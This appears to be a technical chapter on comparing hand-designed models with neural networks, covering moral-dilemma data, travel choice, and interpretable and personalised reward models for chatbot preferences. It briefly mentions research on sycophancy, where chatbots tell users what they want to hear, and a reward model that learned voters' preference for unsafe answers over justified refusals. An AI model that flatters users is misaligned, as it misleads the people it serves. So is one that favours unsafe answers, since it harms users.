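The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest errors and ask what they have in common. In a large dataset this can be misleading. Let $f(x)$ be the true average response to dilemma $x$, let $g(x)$ be the hand-designed model's prediction, and let the recorded response be $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error is then

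$$\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

Only the term $\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]$ reflects a fault in the model. Among millions of different dilemmas, some will have extreme noise, and these make up most of the largest errors.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the hand-designed model with the network's prediction $\hat f(x)$ instead of the data:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(\hat f-f)] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f-f)^2]$$

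The last two terms come from the network's errors, which shrink as it gets more data. Once their sum is smaller than $\sigma^2$, the network's predictions estimate the truth better than the raw answers do. Nobody can observe this point directly, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed that they had reached it when the network began to predict better than the hand-designed model.

The hand-designed model disagreed most with the data on a dilemma in which a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and can swerve into a dog and three cats. Of the 649 people who answered, 99.4 per cent chose to kill the humans, compared with between 11 and 26 per cent in 44 similar dilemmas. The hand-designed model had predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8, both in line with the similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise. Sampling error can't be the whole explanation,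 because with 649 independent answers it would be about 1.5 points. Repeated submissions or a recording fault seem more likely. A researcher who treated this disagreement as a flaw in the model would have added a feature that favours animals.

The hand-designed model disagreed most with the network on dilemmas in which the car could stay in its lane and kill a human who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. Most people swerved, as the network predicted. The hand-designed model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together exceeded the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. The next group of disagreements led them to add a similar rule for choices between young and old people.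 Both contrasts were among six that the designers of the Moral Machine had deliberately varied, so Agrawal and colleagues added the other four. In later rounds they added contrasts for criminals, pregnant women and doctors, and then combinations of the contrasts with the signal and the car's position.

An automatic search did not find the six contrasts. It began with 1,562 features, made up of the 22 original features and all their two-way and three-way interactions, and repeatedly removed those whose weights could plausibly be zero. After 14 rounds, 181 features remained, and accuracy had never exceeded 75.9 per cent. The model with the six contrasts reached 76.0 per cent with only 28 features. Each contrast depends on many characters at once, and Agrawal and colleagues estimate that a search would have needed interactions among at least 20 inputs to represent one.

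People interpreting a network's predictions can see patterns that aren't there, so the researchers tested three of the discoveries on new participants. One was that people do not give criminals the protection they give other humans. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

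Liang describes two similar cases from game theory. In one, researchers looked at games where a machine-learning model predicted people's first moves correctly but the standard theory did not, and noticed that the players were avoiding risk. In the other, the standard model of repeated play was only about 30 per cent complete. Researchers studied which inputs most affected the machine-learning model's predictions and found that players sorted their moves into two classes and avoided repeating a class. In both cases the researchers added the missing pattern to the theory, which then predicted as well as the machine-learning model.

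In these examples, the network helped most during development, and the final model did not include it. The plot of user 1's learned feature in the driving study could help development in the same way. The approach first needs enough data to train a trustworthy network. For a car, that probably means pooling many drivers' answers, and a pooled network would miss tastes that only a few drivers have.

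### An upper bound that is too high

Both the network and the final hand-designed model mispredict nearly a quarter of the decisions. To find out how many of these errors any model could avoid, Agrawal and colleagues built a lookup table with the majority answer to each dilemma. Its accuracy was 80.4 per cent, which they call an empirical upper bound. However, they tested the table on the same decisions they used to build it, as they point out, but tested all the other models on new dilemmas.

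Testing a table on its own data overstates its accuracy. If only one person answered a dilemma, the table always matches that answer. If three people answered, and each had a 70 per cent chance of choosing to swerve, the best possible accuracy on new answers is 70 per cent, but the majority answer matches 79 per cent of the three original answers on average. The real ceiling is therefore below 80.4 per cent, by an amount that depends on how many dilemmas had few answers.

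Taken at face value, the bound implies that the model with 22 weights is 84 per cent complete and the network 88 per cent. The true figures are higher, and they apply only to predictions that ignore who is answering, because the models use one set of weights for visitors from 200 countries.

### Measured completeness in other tasks

Fudenberg and colleagues could estimate ceilings more reliably because their datasets had many answers to each question and they tested their lookup tables on held-out answers. They examined three tasks.

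| Task | Hand-designed model | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a value on a lottery | Expected utility | 11% |
| Putting a value on a lottery | Prospect theory | 95% |
| First move in games with no clearly inferior option | Cognitive hierarchy | 68% |
| First move in games where another outcome has a much higher joint payoff | Cognitive hierarchy | 67% |
| First move in games with one option that looks much the best | Cognitive hierarchy | 97% |
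| Last of eight invented coin flips | Drawing from an urn without replacement | 10% |
| Last of eight invented coin flips | Fading influence of earlier flips | 14% |

(The introduction to the paper gives 24 per cent for the best model of coin flips, but the errors in its results give 14.)

The lottery data contain 8,906 valuations by 179 students, who stated the sure payment they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. Expected utility and prospect theory both take the two prizes and the probability of the first as inputs. Expected utility has one free parameter, for how much less each additional franc is worth. Prospect theory has four, which let it account for people treating losses differently from gains and misjudging probabilities. Completeness rises from 11 per cent with expected utility to 95 per cent with prospect theory, so nearly all of expected utility's shortfall was due to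 its formula, not its inputs.

For these lotteries, a network that received only the prizes and the probability could hardly improve on prospect theory, but information about how a person answered other lotteries could improve the predictions. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, then made separate predictions for each group. The lookup table's mean squared error was 55.5 with the groups and 65.6 without them. The comparison is inexact because the two tests used different subsets of the data, but the difference is several times the 1.8 that separated prospect theory from the original lookup table.

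A theory can also have high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit many different patterns of answers. Liang reports a measure of how much a theory rules out, which is 0 if the theory can fit any pattern and 1 if it fits random patterns no better than a simple baseline does. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 on lotteries with two prizes, so it might have fitted the students' valuations almost as well if the students had behaved quite differently. This weakens the case that its features are the ones people use, though it doesn't make its predictions worse.

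The coin flips are at the other extreme. People who try to imitate a coin switch between heads and tails too often, and both theories capture part of this habit. Their low completeness could mean that they lack the right features or combine them badly. Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan tested this in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) by giving standard machine-learning algorithms features that researchers had already proposed. The algorithms predicted almost as well as the lookup table, and they kept much of the improvement when limited to a few features. Researchers had therefore identified roughly the right features but had not found the right way to combine them. In a later analysis of the same coin flips, Fudenberg and colleagues found that a table based only on the number of heads in the first seven flips is 59 per cent complete, four times as complete as the better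 theory.

It is hard to guess in advance which of these situations applies. Liang lists several tasks where economic models are nearly complete, including predicting how people value lotteries with three prizes and the average rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. She also lists tasks where machine learning predicts much better than economic models, such as how people value lotteries with unknown probabilities, or how often they choose one lottery over another. Whether the two lists differ in any systematic way is, she says, an open question. When the gains are modest, noise may be the reason. Fudenberg and colleagues make this point about several algorithmic models of choice, including one by Plonsky and co-authors that combines behavioural theories with machine learning.

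Flexible models may also lose their advantage on unfamiliar questions. In a study of risk preferences that Liang describes, machine-learning algorithms predicted better than economic models when the training and test data came from the same source, but worse when they had to extrapolate to different lotteries. A test on held-out answers to similar questions would not reveal this weakness.

### Adding a network to a hand-written utility

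In the studies so far, the network mostly competed with the hand-designed model. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, put the two together to predict how people travel. Transport researchers call the reward of an option its utility, and they usually write it as a weighted sum of travel time, cost and similar variables. Sifringer and colleagues add a second term:

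$$V_i = \beta \cdot x_i + r_i(q;\, w)$$

Here $x_i$ contains the variables of option $i$ in the hand-written part of the formula, $\beta$ contains their weights, and $r_i$ is the output of a neural network with inputs $q$ and parameters $w$. The probability of choosing an option is its $e^{V}$ divided by the sum of $e^{V}$ over all options, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to three or more options. This is the mixed model from the driving study, with the added condition that no variable may appear in both $x$ and $q$.

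The condition keeps the weights meaningful. Suppose travel time $t$ appears in both parts. Then for any number $c$,

$$\beta t + r(t) = (\beta + c)\,t + \left[r(t) - c\,t\right]$$

The two sides predict the same choices, so no amount of data can determine whether the weight on time is $\beta$ or $\beta + c$. The estimate will depend on the network's random starting values and on how training splits the effect of time between the two parts. If time is not an input to the network, an extra minute changes the utility by exactly $\beta$, and the data can determine that number.

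The mixed model of Katz and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its network takes in the state from which all four hand-designed features are calculated. If a driver's true weight on speed is 0.6, a model with a weight of 0.2 and a network that supplies the other 0.4 would make the same predictions. Anyone who read only the 0.2 weight would conclude that the driver cared little about speed. This doesn't affect the driving study's predictions, but it means that the weights on the hand-designed features in its mixed model can't be read as a description of the driver.

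Sifringer and colleagues measured the effect with simulated travellers whose true utility was

$$V = -p + 0.5a + 0.5b + qc$$

The product $qc$ stands for an interaction that the researcher does not know about. Each of the 100 repetitions used 1,000 newly generated choices for fitting and 200 for testing.

| Model | Test accuracy | Average error in the weight on $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of all five variables | 66% | 27% |
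| Network with all five variables | 74% | no such weight |
| Sum and network, both with all five variables | 75% | 60% |
| Sum with $p$, $a$, $b$; network with $q$, $c$ | 76% | 7% |
| True formula, weights fitted | 77% | 6% |

The shared inputs lowered accuracy by only one point, but they made the weight far less accurate than in the plain weighted sum. The ratio between the weights on $p$ and $a$, which measures how much of one a traveller would give up for the other, was off by 460 per cent on average. With separate inputs, the weight was almost as accurate as if the researchers had known the true formula.

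This was a favourable test, because the researchers gave the network exactly the two variables that the weighted sum handled wrongly. In practice, an engineer has to decide which variables go into the weighted sum and which go into the network, and the network can't correct a mistake in that decision. For example, user 1's network in the driving study seems to have changed how the reward depends on heading, and separate inputs would have prevented that improvement. The engineer therefore has to choose between interpretable weights and a network that can repair the hand-designed features. Sifringer and colleagues mention a later hybrid by Han and co-authors that partly avoids this choice by using a network to learn how a weight varies with the traveller's characteristics.

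Separate variables can still overlap if they are correlated. In another simulation, Sifringer and colleagues replaced $q$ with a variable correlated with $p$. Up to a correlation of 0.4, the weights were about as good as with the true formula, and up to 0.8 they were better than those of the plain weighted sums. The researchers also tried fitting the weights first and freezing them before training the network. The network improved the predictions, but the weights kept their original errors, and the final model predicted worse than one with both parts trained together.

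### Travel choices

Sifringer and colleagues then used a 1998 Swiss survey about the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train. Respondents chose between car, train and Swissmetro for various trips. The hand-written utility came from earlier research and used seven variables, including time, cost, frequency and luggage. It left out eight others, such as income, trip purpose and destination. The models below were fitted to 7,234 choices and tested on 1,802. Guessing at random gives a log loss of 1.10.

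| Variables in the weighted sum | Variables in the network | Test log loss | Francs a traveller would pay to save a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven | None | 0.795 | 1.93 |
| All | None | 0.734 | 1.25 |
| The original seven | The same seven | 0.698 | 1.28 |
| The original seven | The eight unused ones | 0.655 | 1.13 |
| Time, cost and frequency | All the others | 0.615 | 1.06 |

The log losses are the published totals divided by the number of test choices. The last column is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. (The published table of these values shows the inverse ratio.)

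These rows separate the two sources of gain that the theory describes, a better formula and new information. A network given the same seven variables as the weighted sum can only improve the formula, and it reduces the loss by 0.097. Adding the unused variables to the weighted sum, without a network, reduces the loss by 0.061, mostly through new information. The best model has both advantages and reduces the loss by 0.180. This hand-written utility was far from complete, and the learned part added a great deal.

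Part of the gain may not carry over to new travellers. Each respondent answered questions about several trips. If some of a person's answers were in the training data and others in the test data, the network could partly identify that person from their income, origin and destination. Testing the model only on people who were not in the training data would show whether the full gain carries over.

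The hand-written model's estimate of the value of a minute was nearly twice the best model's. A transport planner deciding whether to build a faster line could reach a different decision depending on which estimate they used. Nobody knows the true value for these travellers, so the lower estimate could be wrong, although the simulations suggest that a better-fitting model with separate inputs gives more accurate weights. The figure of 1.28 is the least trustworthy because time and cost appear in both parts of that model.

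A second Swiss survey is closer to the case where a hand-designed model already predicts well. It had only 1,376 usable answers, and earlier researchers had carefully worked out a utility formula for it. That formula predicted 76.7 per cent of 287 test answers correctly. Adding a network for the variables it left out raised accuracy to 79.2 per cent, or about seven more correct answers. When Sifringer and colleagues cut the formula down to time, cost and distance and left everything else to the network, the model overfitted and predicted poorly. The full formula had kept the network from fitting noise in the small sample.

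They suggest that a small gain from the learned part is a sign of a well-specified utility. This is a reasonable first guess, but as with user 3 in the driving study, the network may have had too few answers to learn from. In their own results, a small network with all the variables and no hand-written part did better than the mixed model, reaching 81.3 per cent on the same test, though it needed more tuning and its results varied more between training runs. If its lead is real, the hand-written utility still had room for improvement that the mixed model did not find.

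## Preference data for language models

Chatbot answers have no physical measurements like a car's speed or lane position, so developers usually train a large network to learn features from the text. Predicting people's choices may not require such a large network. If people choose between answers mostly for a few simple reasons, such as a clear layout or a direct reply, a short list of features should predict their choices nearly as well.

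Researchers used to choose in advance which reasons for a preference to test. Singhal and co-authors, for example, studied the length of answers, and Sharma and co-authors (2023) studied sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Such studies can only find preferences that researchers think to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead used software to compile the list of reasons.

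### A list of 32 features

The method starts from text embeddings. A language model turns a text into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each pair of answers, Movva and colleagues subtract one embedding from the other. The resulting 1,536 differences, $e_\Delta$, describe how the two answers differ, but none of them has a readable meaning by itself.

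A small network called a sparse autoencoder then compresses the differences and tries to reconstruct them. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$z = \text{top}_K(W e_\Delta), \qquad \hat e_\Delta = V z$$

The list $z$ has 32 entries. The operation $\text{top}_K$ keeps only the largest and sets the others to zero, leaving about four for an average pair. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and $V$ to bring $\hat e_\Delta$ as close as possible to $e_\Delta$. Because so few entries are nonzero for each pair, the network does this best when each entry stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive entry means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative entry means that the second has more.

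For each feature, a language model then reads five pairs with a high value of that feature and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each pair fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the description if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features pass this test in an average dataset.

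The last step is a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from $z$. This is the same kind of model as the weighted sum of four driving features, but it uses 32 features that nobody designed by hand.

The study uses people's choices only in this last step. The autoencoder picks out the ways in which answers differ most, whether or not people care about them. It could easily miss a rare difference that decides the choice, such as a false statement in one of two otherwise similar answers. An engineer who knew the task might have put accuracy on the list. The study therefore tests how well a short list can predict preferences. Because it doesn't test how well engineers can write such a list, a hand-designed one could do better or worse.

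The list is also harder to interpret than the descriptions suggest. The regression uses the features' numerical values, which on average correlate at only 0.33 with judgements based on the descriptions. Someone who scored answers by reading the descriptions would get quite different numbers, and their predictions might be worse.

### How close the list comes to a reward model

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and plotted the AUC for five of them. For comparison, they fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters as a reward model on each dataset. They also fitted a logistic regression to all 1,536 embedding differences.

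| Dataset | 32 features | All 1,536 differences | Reward model | List's share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

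(The last figure is the average of the five percentages. The average AUCs themselves give 65 per cent.)

On LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the list of hand-designed features predicts almost as well as the reward model. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, the list recovers less than a third of the reward model's gain.

The middle column helps show where the loss comes from. Before rounding, the list falls 0.093 short of the reward model on average. Cutting 1,536 differences down to 32 features accounts for 0.030 of this, and the other 0.063 is the gap between the regression on the full embedding and the reward model. So about two thirds of the loss would remain even if the list kept everything a weighted sum can extract from the embedding. The reward model reads the prompt and the answer word by word and can combine what it finds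 in any way, which a weighted sum of embedding differences can't do.

A longer list of features does not help much either. In the conference version of the paper, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) varied the number of features from 16 to 128 and found no improvement in AUC beyond 32. The additional features still often described meaningful differences between answers. On Community Alignment, the number of distinct features with reliable descriptions rose from 24 to 72.

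More comparisons of the same kind would not close the gap, because the short list nearly reaches its lowest possible log loss long before all the data is used. By the $k/(2n)$ rule, estimating 32 weights and a constant from 5,000 comparisons adds about 0.003 to the log loss. HH-RLHF contains about 160,000 comparisons before any filtering, enough to reduce that addition to about 0.0001.

These results cover only questions without an objectively correct answer. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics and coding questions because the choice there may depend mostly on correctness, and an embedding is unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. A list built from embeddings would probably do worse on mathematics and coding questions.

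### Features whose value depends on the prompt

One reason for the poor result on HH-RLHF is that the 32 features come from the answers alone. Annotators tended to reject answers that helped with violent or illegal requests, but they also tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. Whether it is good to decline therefore depends on what the user asked, but a weighted sum gives a feature such as "declines to answer" the same weight for every prompt. As with the robot and the stove, the model needs features that combine two things, here the answer and the prompt.

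Movva and colleagues tested this by adding prompt-response interaction terms to the regression on embeddings. The AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model, but the average gain over all datasets was only 0.009. More complex combinations might close more of the gap, and the reward model may also detect whether an answer is correct for the prompt.

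A feature's weight can also be misleading when it doesn't take the prompt into account. On Community Alignment, an answer that emphasised environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. The examples suggest that annotators were probably rejecting digressions rather than environmentalism. When a user asked for help with building a first website, for instance, one answer began by recommending a web host that runs on renewable energy. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation because 75 per cent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model with a negative weight on sustainability would predict these choices well, but it would also mark down a relevant answer to a question about solar panels.

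The weights also change from one dataset to another. A flippant joke raises an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowers it on HH-RLHF. Developers often train one reward model on several datasets. If the model has a single weight for jokes, the opposing preferences partly cancel, and the fitted weight may suit none of the datasets.

A list of features can be useful even when it doesn't improve prediction. On LMArena, the feature with the largest effect was refusal, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues found that users usually chose an unsafe answer over a justified refusal in the pairs where this feature was strongest. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the highest values for the feature and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of a separate test rose from 8.9 to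 46.2 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent, and its performance on the other parts did not suffer. The original reward model had learned a preference from the voters that developers would not want a chatbot to follow.

### Written criteria as features

Another way to build a readable list is to write the criteria in words and have a language model score each answer against them, as compositional preference models do. A language model can also propose the criteria. In Inverse Constitutional AI, it reads individual comparisons and suggests principles that might explain them. The software then groups similar principles and ranks them by how well they account for the choices. Unlike the autoencoder, this method uses people's choices from the beginning.

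For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest autoencoder features and the ten strongest written principles, and entered each set in a regression. Of the 50 autoencoder features, 43 were statistically significant, as were 28 of the 50 written principles. When both sets were in the same regression, the numbers fell to 34 and 21. Many written principles therefore carry information that the autoencoder's strongest features lack. The written principles did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where eight remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four autoencoder features.

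The written principles tended to be general, for example that a response should answer the question directly and with specifics. The autoencoder's features were narrower and included the preference for headings and bold text on LMArena. The number of significant features is an imperfect measure of predictive value, because one strong feature can predict preferences better than ten weak ones.

As a further check, some annotators for Community Alignment wrote a sentence or two about why they preferred an answer. A language model judged that 60 per cent of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active for that pair of answers, compared with 33 per cent for four randomly chosen inactive features. The explanations without a match may reflect features missing from the list, but many are brief or vague, and people often misreport why they chose something.

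### Adding hand-designed features to a text model

The studies so far compare a short list with a large network. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, combine the two. They start with a network that reads the text and add four hand-designed features: the length of the answer, whether it is a refusal, how toxic it is, and how similar in meaning it is to the prompt. The reward is

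$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + \phi \cdot f(x,y) + \text{interactions between } h \text{ and } f$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $h$ is the network's internal summary of both, and $f$ holds the four features. This is a mixed model built in the opposite order from the one in the driving study.

They tested ten pretrained language models on HH-RLHF, with between 70 million and about seven billion parameters. The four features improved every one of them, by 0.07 to 0.10 in AUC. The results for the best model were:

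| Features added to the text | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% |
| Refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Similarity to the prompt | 0.79 | 77% |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| All four | 0.84 | 83% |

A gain of 11 percentage points from four simple measurements is surprisingly large. Each measurement is computed from text the network already reads, so it adds no information about the pair. The models that score toxicity and similarity add knowledge from their own training, which could make those features easier to use. But a network should be able to learn the length of an answer by itself from 160,800 comparisons.

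A weak starting point could explain part of the gain. The reward model of Movva and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.789 on HH-RLHF from text alone, well above Oprea and Bâra's 0.74. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Movva and colleagues filtered the dataset, and Oprea and Bâra do not make clear how they defined positive and negative cases for the AUC. Chance in the choice of test pairs is not a plausible explanation for the gain, because with 8,550 pairs the standard error of the accuracy is about half a percentage point. However, the paper gives no error bars for repeated training runs.

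The descriptive statistics in the paper also make the result puzzling. Chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72 to 73 per cent of answers in both groups counted as refusals. If the two refusal rates are equal, the chosen answer is the only refusal in a pair as often as the rejected one is, so the feature predicts nothing by itself. A rate this high also suggests that the indicator counts many answers that are not refusals. Oprea and Bâra argue that features that are weak alone become useful together, and a refusal could count in an answer's favour after a harmful request and against it after a harmless one. But the four features' separate gains in AUC add up to 0.16, while all four together gain 0.10, which looks more like the features overlap than strengthen each other.

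Oprea and Bâra's evidence that similarity and toxicity are weak predictors of preference is less clear than their paper suggests. They plot the values for chosen and rejected answers separately and find that the two distributions nearly coincide. But if similarity varied from 0.5 to 0.9 across prompts and was always 0.01 higher for the chosen answer, the distributions would look nearly identical even though the feature would predict every choice. A feature's predictive power depends on the difference within each pair, which they plot only for length.

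A model with the four features and no text would be a useful control. If it predicted preferences barely better than chance, the gain from adding the features would have to come from their interactions with the text or from a change in how the network trains. Until someone repeats the experiment with a stronger text model, it is weak evidence that hand-designed features add much to a good reward model for text.

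### Shared features with personal weights

All these models predict what people choose on average. If half the users pick the first of two answers 90 per cent of the time and the other half pick it 10 per cent of the time, a model that doesn't take the user's identity as an input can be right only half the time. With that input, it can be right 90 per cent of the time.

A separate network for each user would need far more answers than most people would give. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose to share the features and personalise only the weights:

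$$r_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi_\theta(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_\theta$ is a network shared by all users, with $d$ outputs, and $w_h$ is a list of $d$ weights for user $h$. Training fits the network and every user's weights together, using many people's answers. For a new user, the software freezes the network and fits only that user's weights by ordinary logistic regression.

For the new user, the model is as simple as the hand-designed one in the driving study, but its features are learned from other people's choices. Barreto and colleagues point out that engineers could add hand-designed features to these. The approach might have suited the driving study, where each network had only 70 answers to learn from. A network shared by all the drivers would have had 1,050, and each driver would still have had their own weights.

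### More answers or more people

A developer with a budget for 1,500 comparisons can ask a few people many questions or many people a few. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that shows what each choice costs. Suppose the developer draws $m$ raters at random from the population of users and collects $n$ answers from each. The loss of a fixed reward model on these answers then varies around its true average in the population, with variance

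$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss among one person's answers, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of people's average losses. Collecting more answers per person shrinks only the first term. The second term reflects which people the developer happened to recruit, and only recruiting more people can reduce it.

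Bernstein's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, turns this variance into a guarantee. If the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured loss differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

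The following figures use invented variances of 0.04 within people and 0.01 between them, with $\delta = 0.05$:

| Raters | Answers from each | Standard deviation of the measured loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 0.026 | 0.19 |
| 15 | No limit | 0.026 | 0.19 |
| 150 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.017 |

With 15 raters, even unlimited further answers would bring almost no improvement. Spreading the same 1,500 answers over 150 people cuts the standard deviation by more than half. The bound is several times larger than the standard deviation because it must hold for any distribution with these variances, but the designs rank in the same order on both. The same reasoning applies to the average gain in the driving study, where asking the 15 participants more questions would have measured their own gains more precisely but revealed little more about other drivers.

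Taken literally, the bound implies that a developer should collect one answer from each rater. That works for measuring the loss of a fixed model, but not for learning personal weights, because one answer can't determine a rater's 32 weights. The shared network would therefore have little evidence about which tastes go together in the same person. In practice, a developer needs enough answers per rater to tell the raters apart and enough raters to represent the users.

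A second bound covers the model that training selects, rather than one fixed in advance. It has almost the same form, but $g$ also includes the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have selected. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the size of the model class, but only slowly because of the logarithm.

Barreto and colleagues use this bound to compare models that distinguish between users with models that do not. If all users have the same preferences, the best user-specific model treats everyone alike, so the simpler class already contains it. Personal weights then enlarge the set of models to choose from without lowering the best achievable loss, and the bound stays the same or gets worse. When users disagree, personal weights can lower that loss, possibly by a lot. Adding a learned feature to a hand-designed list that is already sufficient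 likewise enlarges the set of models without lowering the best achievable loss.

### Tests with simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested the model with simulated users. They defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs, and its share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user likes or dislikes each property, which allows 8,192 different users. Liked properties raise an answer's score, disliked ones lower it, and the user always picks the answer with the higher score. In the standard setting, a user had a 70 per cent chance of liking each property. Sixty simulated raters labelled about 61,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers then measured the model's accuracy on 500 new users.

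The reward model never received the 13 properties. It had to learn its own features from the raters' choices. With 32 learned features, its accuracy depended on the number of answers from each new user as follows:

| Answers from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A reward model without personal weights was right about 63 per cent of the time. The personalised model was therefore worse after five answers and better after ten. Most of the benefit came within the first 30 answers, and the next 60 added about two points. (The estimate at 30 answers is uncertain by eight points in either direction.)

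The number of learned features mattered most when users had little in common. With 32 or more features, accuracy hardly fell as users' tastes became more varied, though a perfect list would have needed only 13 features. With 32 or 128 features, the model also kept improving slightly as a new user answered more questions.

Accuracy rose when the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts. However, Barreto and colleagues lengthened the training in proportion, keeping the number of answers per rater about the same, so the models with more raters also had more answers in total. An experiment with a fixed total number of answers would have more directly tested the advice that follows from the bound.

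Another comparison shows why the training has to distinguish between people. Barreto and colleagues kept the features of the ordinary reward model and fitted new weights for each user from ten of that user's answers. Accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.9 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the features learned with personal weights. They conclude that features learned from average opinion don't capture how people differ. This makes sense, because if half of the raters like long answers and half dislike them, length doesn't help to predict the average choice, and training a network on that average does not reward measuring it. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the ordinary model has 1,024 features. Ten answers had to determine 1,024 weights per user instead of 32, so estimation error could account for some of the difference.

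More flexible personal models did worse. Barreto and colleagues also trained small networks together with the new users' weights, on top of a frozen language model. These networks reached 52 to 55 per cent with ten answers and at most about 57 per cent with 100. The general-purpose language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given ten of a user's past choices in the prompt, predicted no better than chance. Both models are now old, and properties such as the share of vowels are an unusual basis for a preference, so this result is weak evidence about current systems or real users.

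A further experiment used existing reward models in place of people. These models had learned from human preferences, so their choices were more realistic than choices based on a preference for adverbs. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases after 50 answers. But Barreto and colleagues had kept only the pairs on which at least three of the models differed from the majority. Personal weights can help most on such pairs, so the gain on ordinary pairs would probably be smaller.

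The best evidence from real people comes from Movva and colleagues, who looked for features whose weights differ between the annotators of Community Alignment. By far the most divisive was a preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues then gave each annotator a personal weight for this feature, starting from the average weight and adjusting it using up to 16 of the annotator's conversations. The AUC on the same annotators' other conversations rose by up to 1.1 per cent. This is far less than the gains with simulated users, but it comes from one feature, which they chose partly because personalising it seemed harmless. When they used only a few conversations, the gains were larger if they chose ones in which the answers differed strongly in layout.

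### Label noise or missing features

When a reward model for text stops improving, the remaining errors may come from inconsistent answers or from features that the model lacks. The two causes affect the AUC differently. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels, chosen at random, are wrong, and that both answers in a pair are equally likely to be the recorded favourite. The measured AUC is then

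$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-2\varepsilon)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 has a measured AUC of only 0.74. Random label errors multiply the gain over chance by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, for every model tested on those labels, so the factor cancels when we divide one model's gain by another's. Such errors therefore can't explain why the short list achieves only 30 per cent of the reward model's gain on HH-RLHF. The list must lack information, or its features must be combined badly, or both.

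The comparison is less informative on LMArena, where the list and the reward model have nearly the same AUC, about 0.7. Both could be close to the noise ceiling, or both could lack the same features. A better model would settle the question only if it predicted the same labels more accurately. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues tried a reward model with eight billion parameters instead of three billion, and accuracy rose only from 68.6 to 68.7 per cent, so model size was apparently not the limit. Accuracy may have been limited by noise, too few comparisons, or a lack of facts about who was choosing. Personal weights can recover accuracy lost to disagreement between people, but not accuracy lost when one person answers inconsistently.

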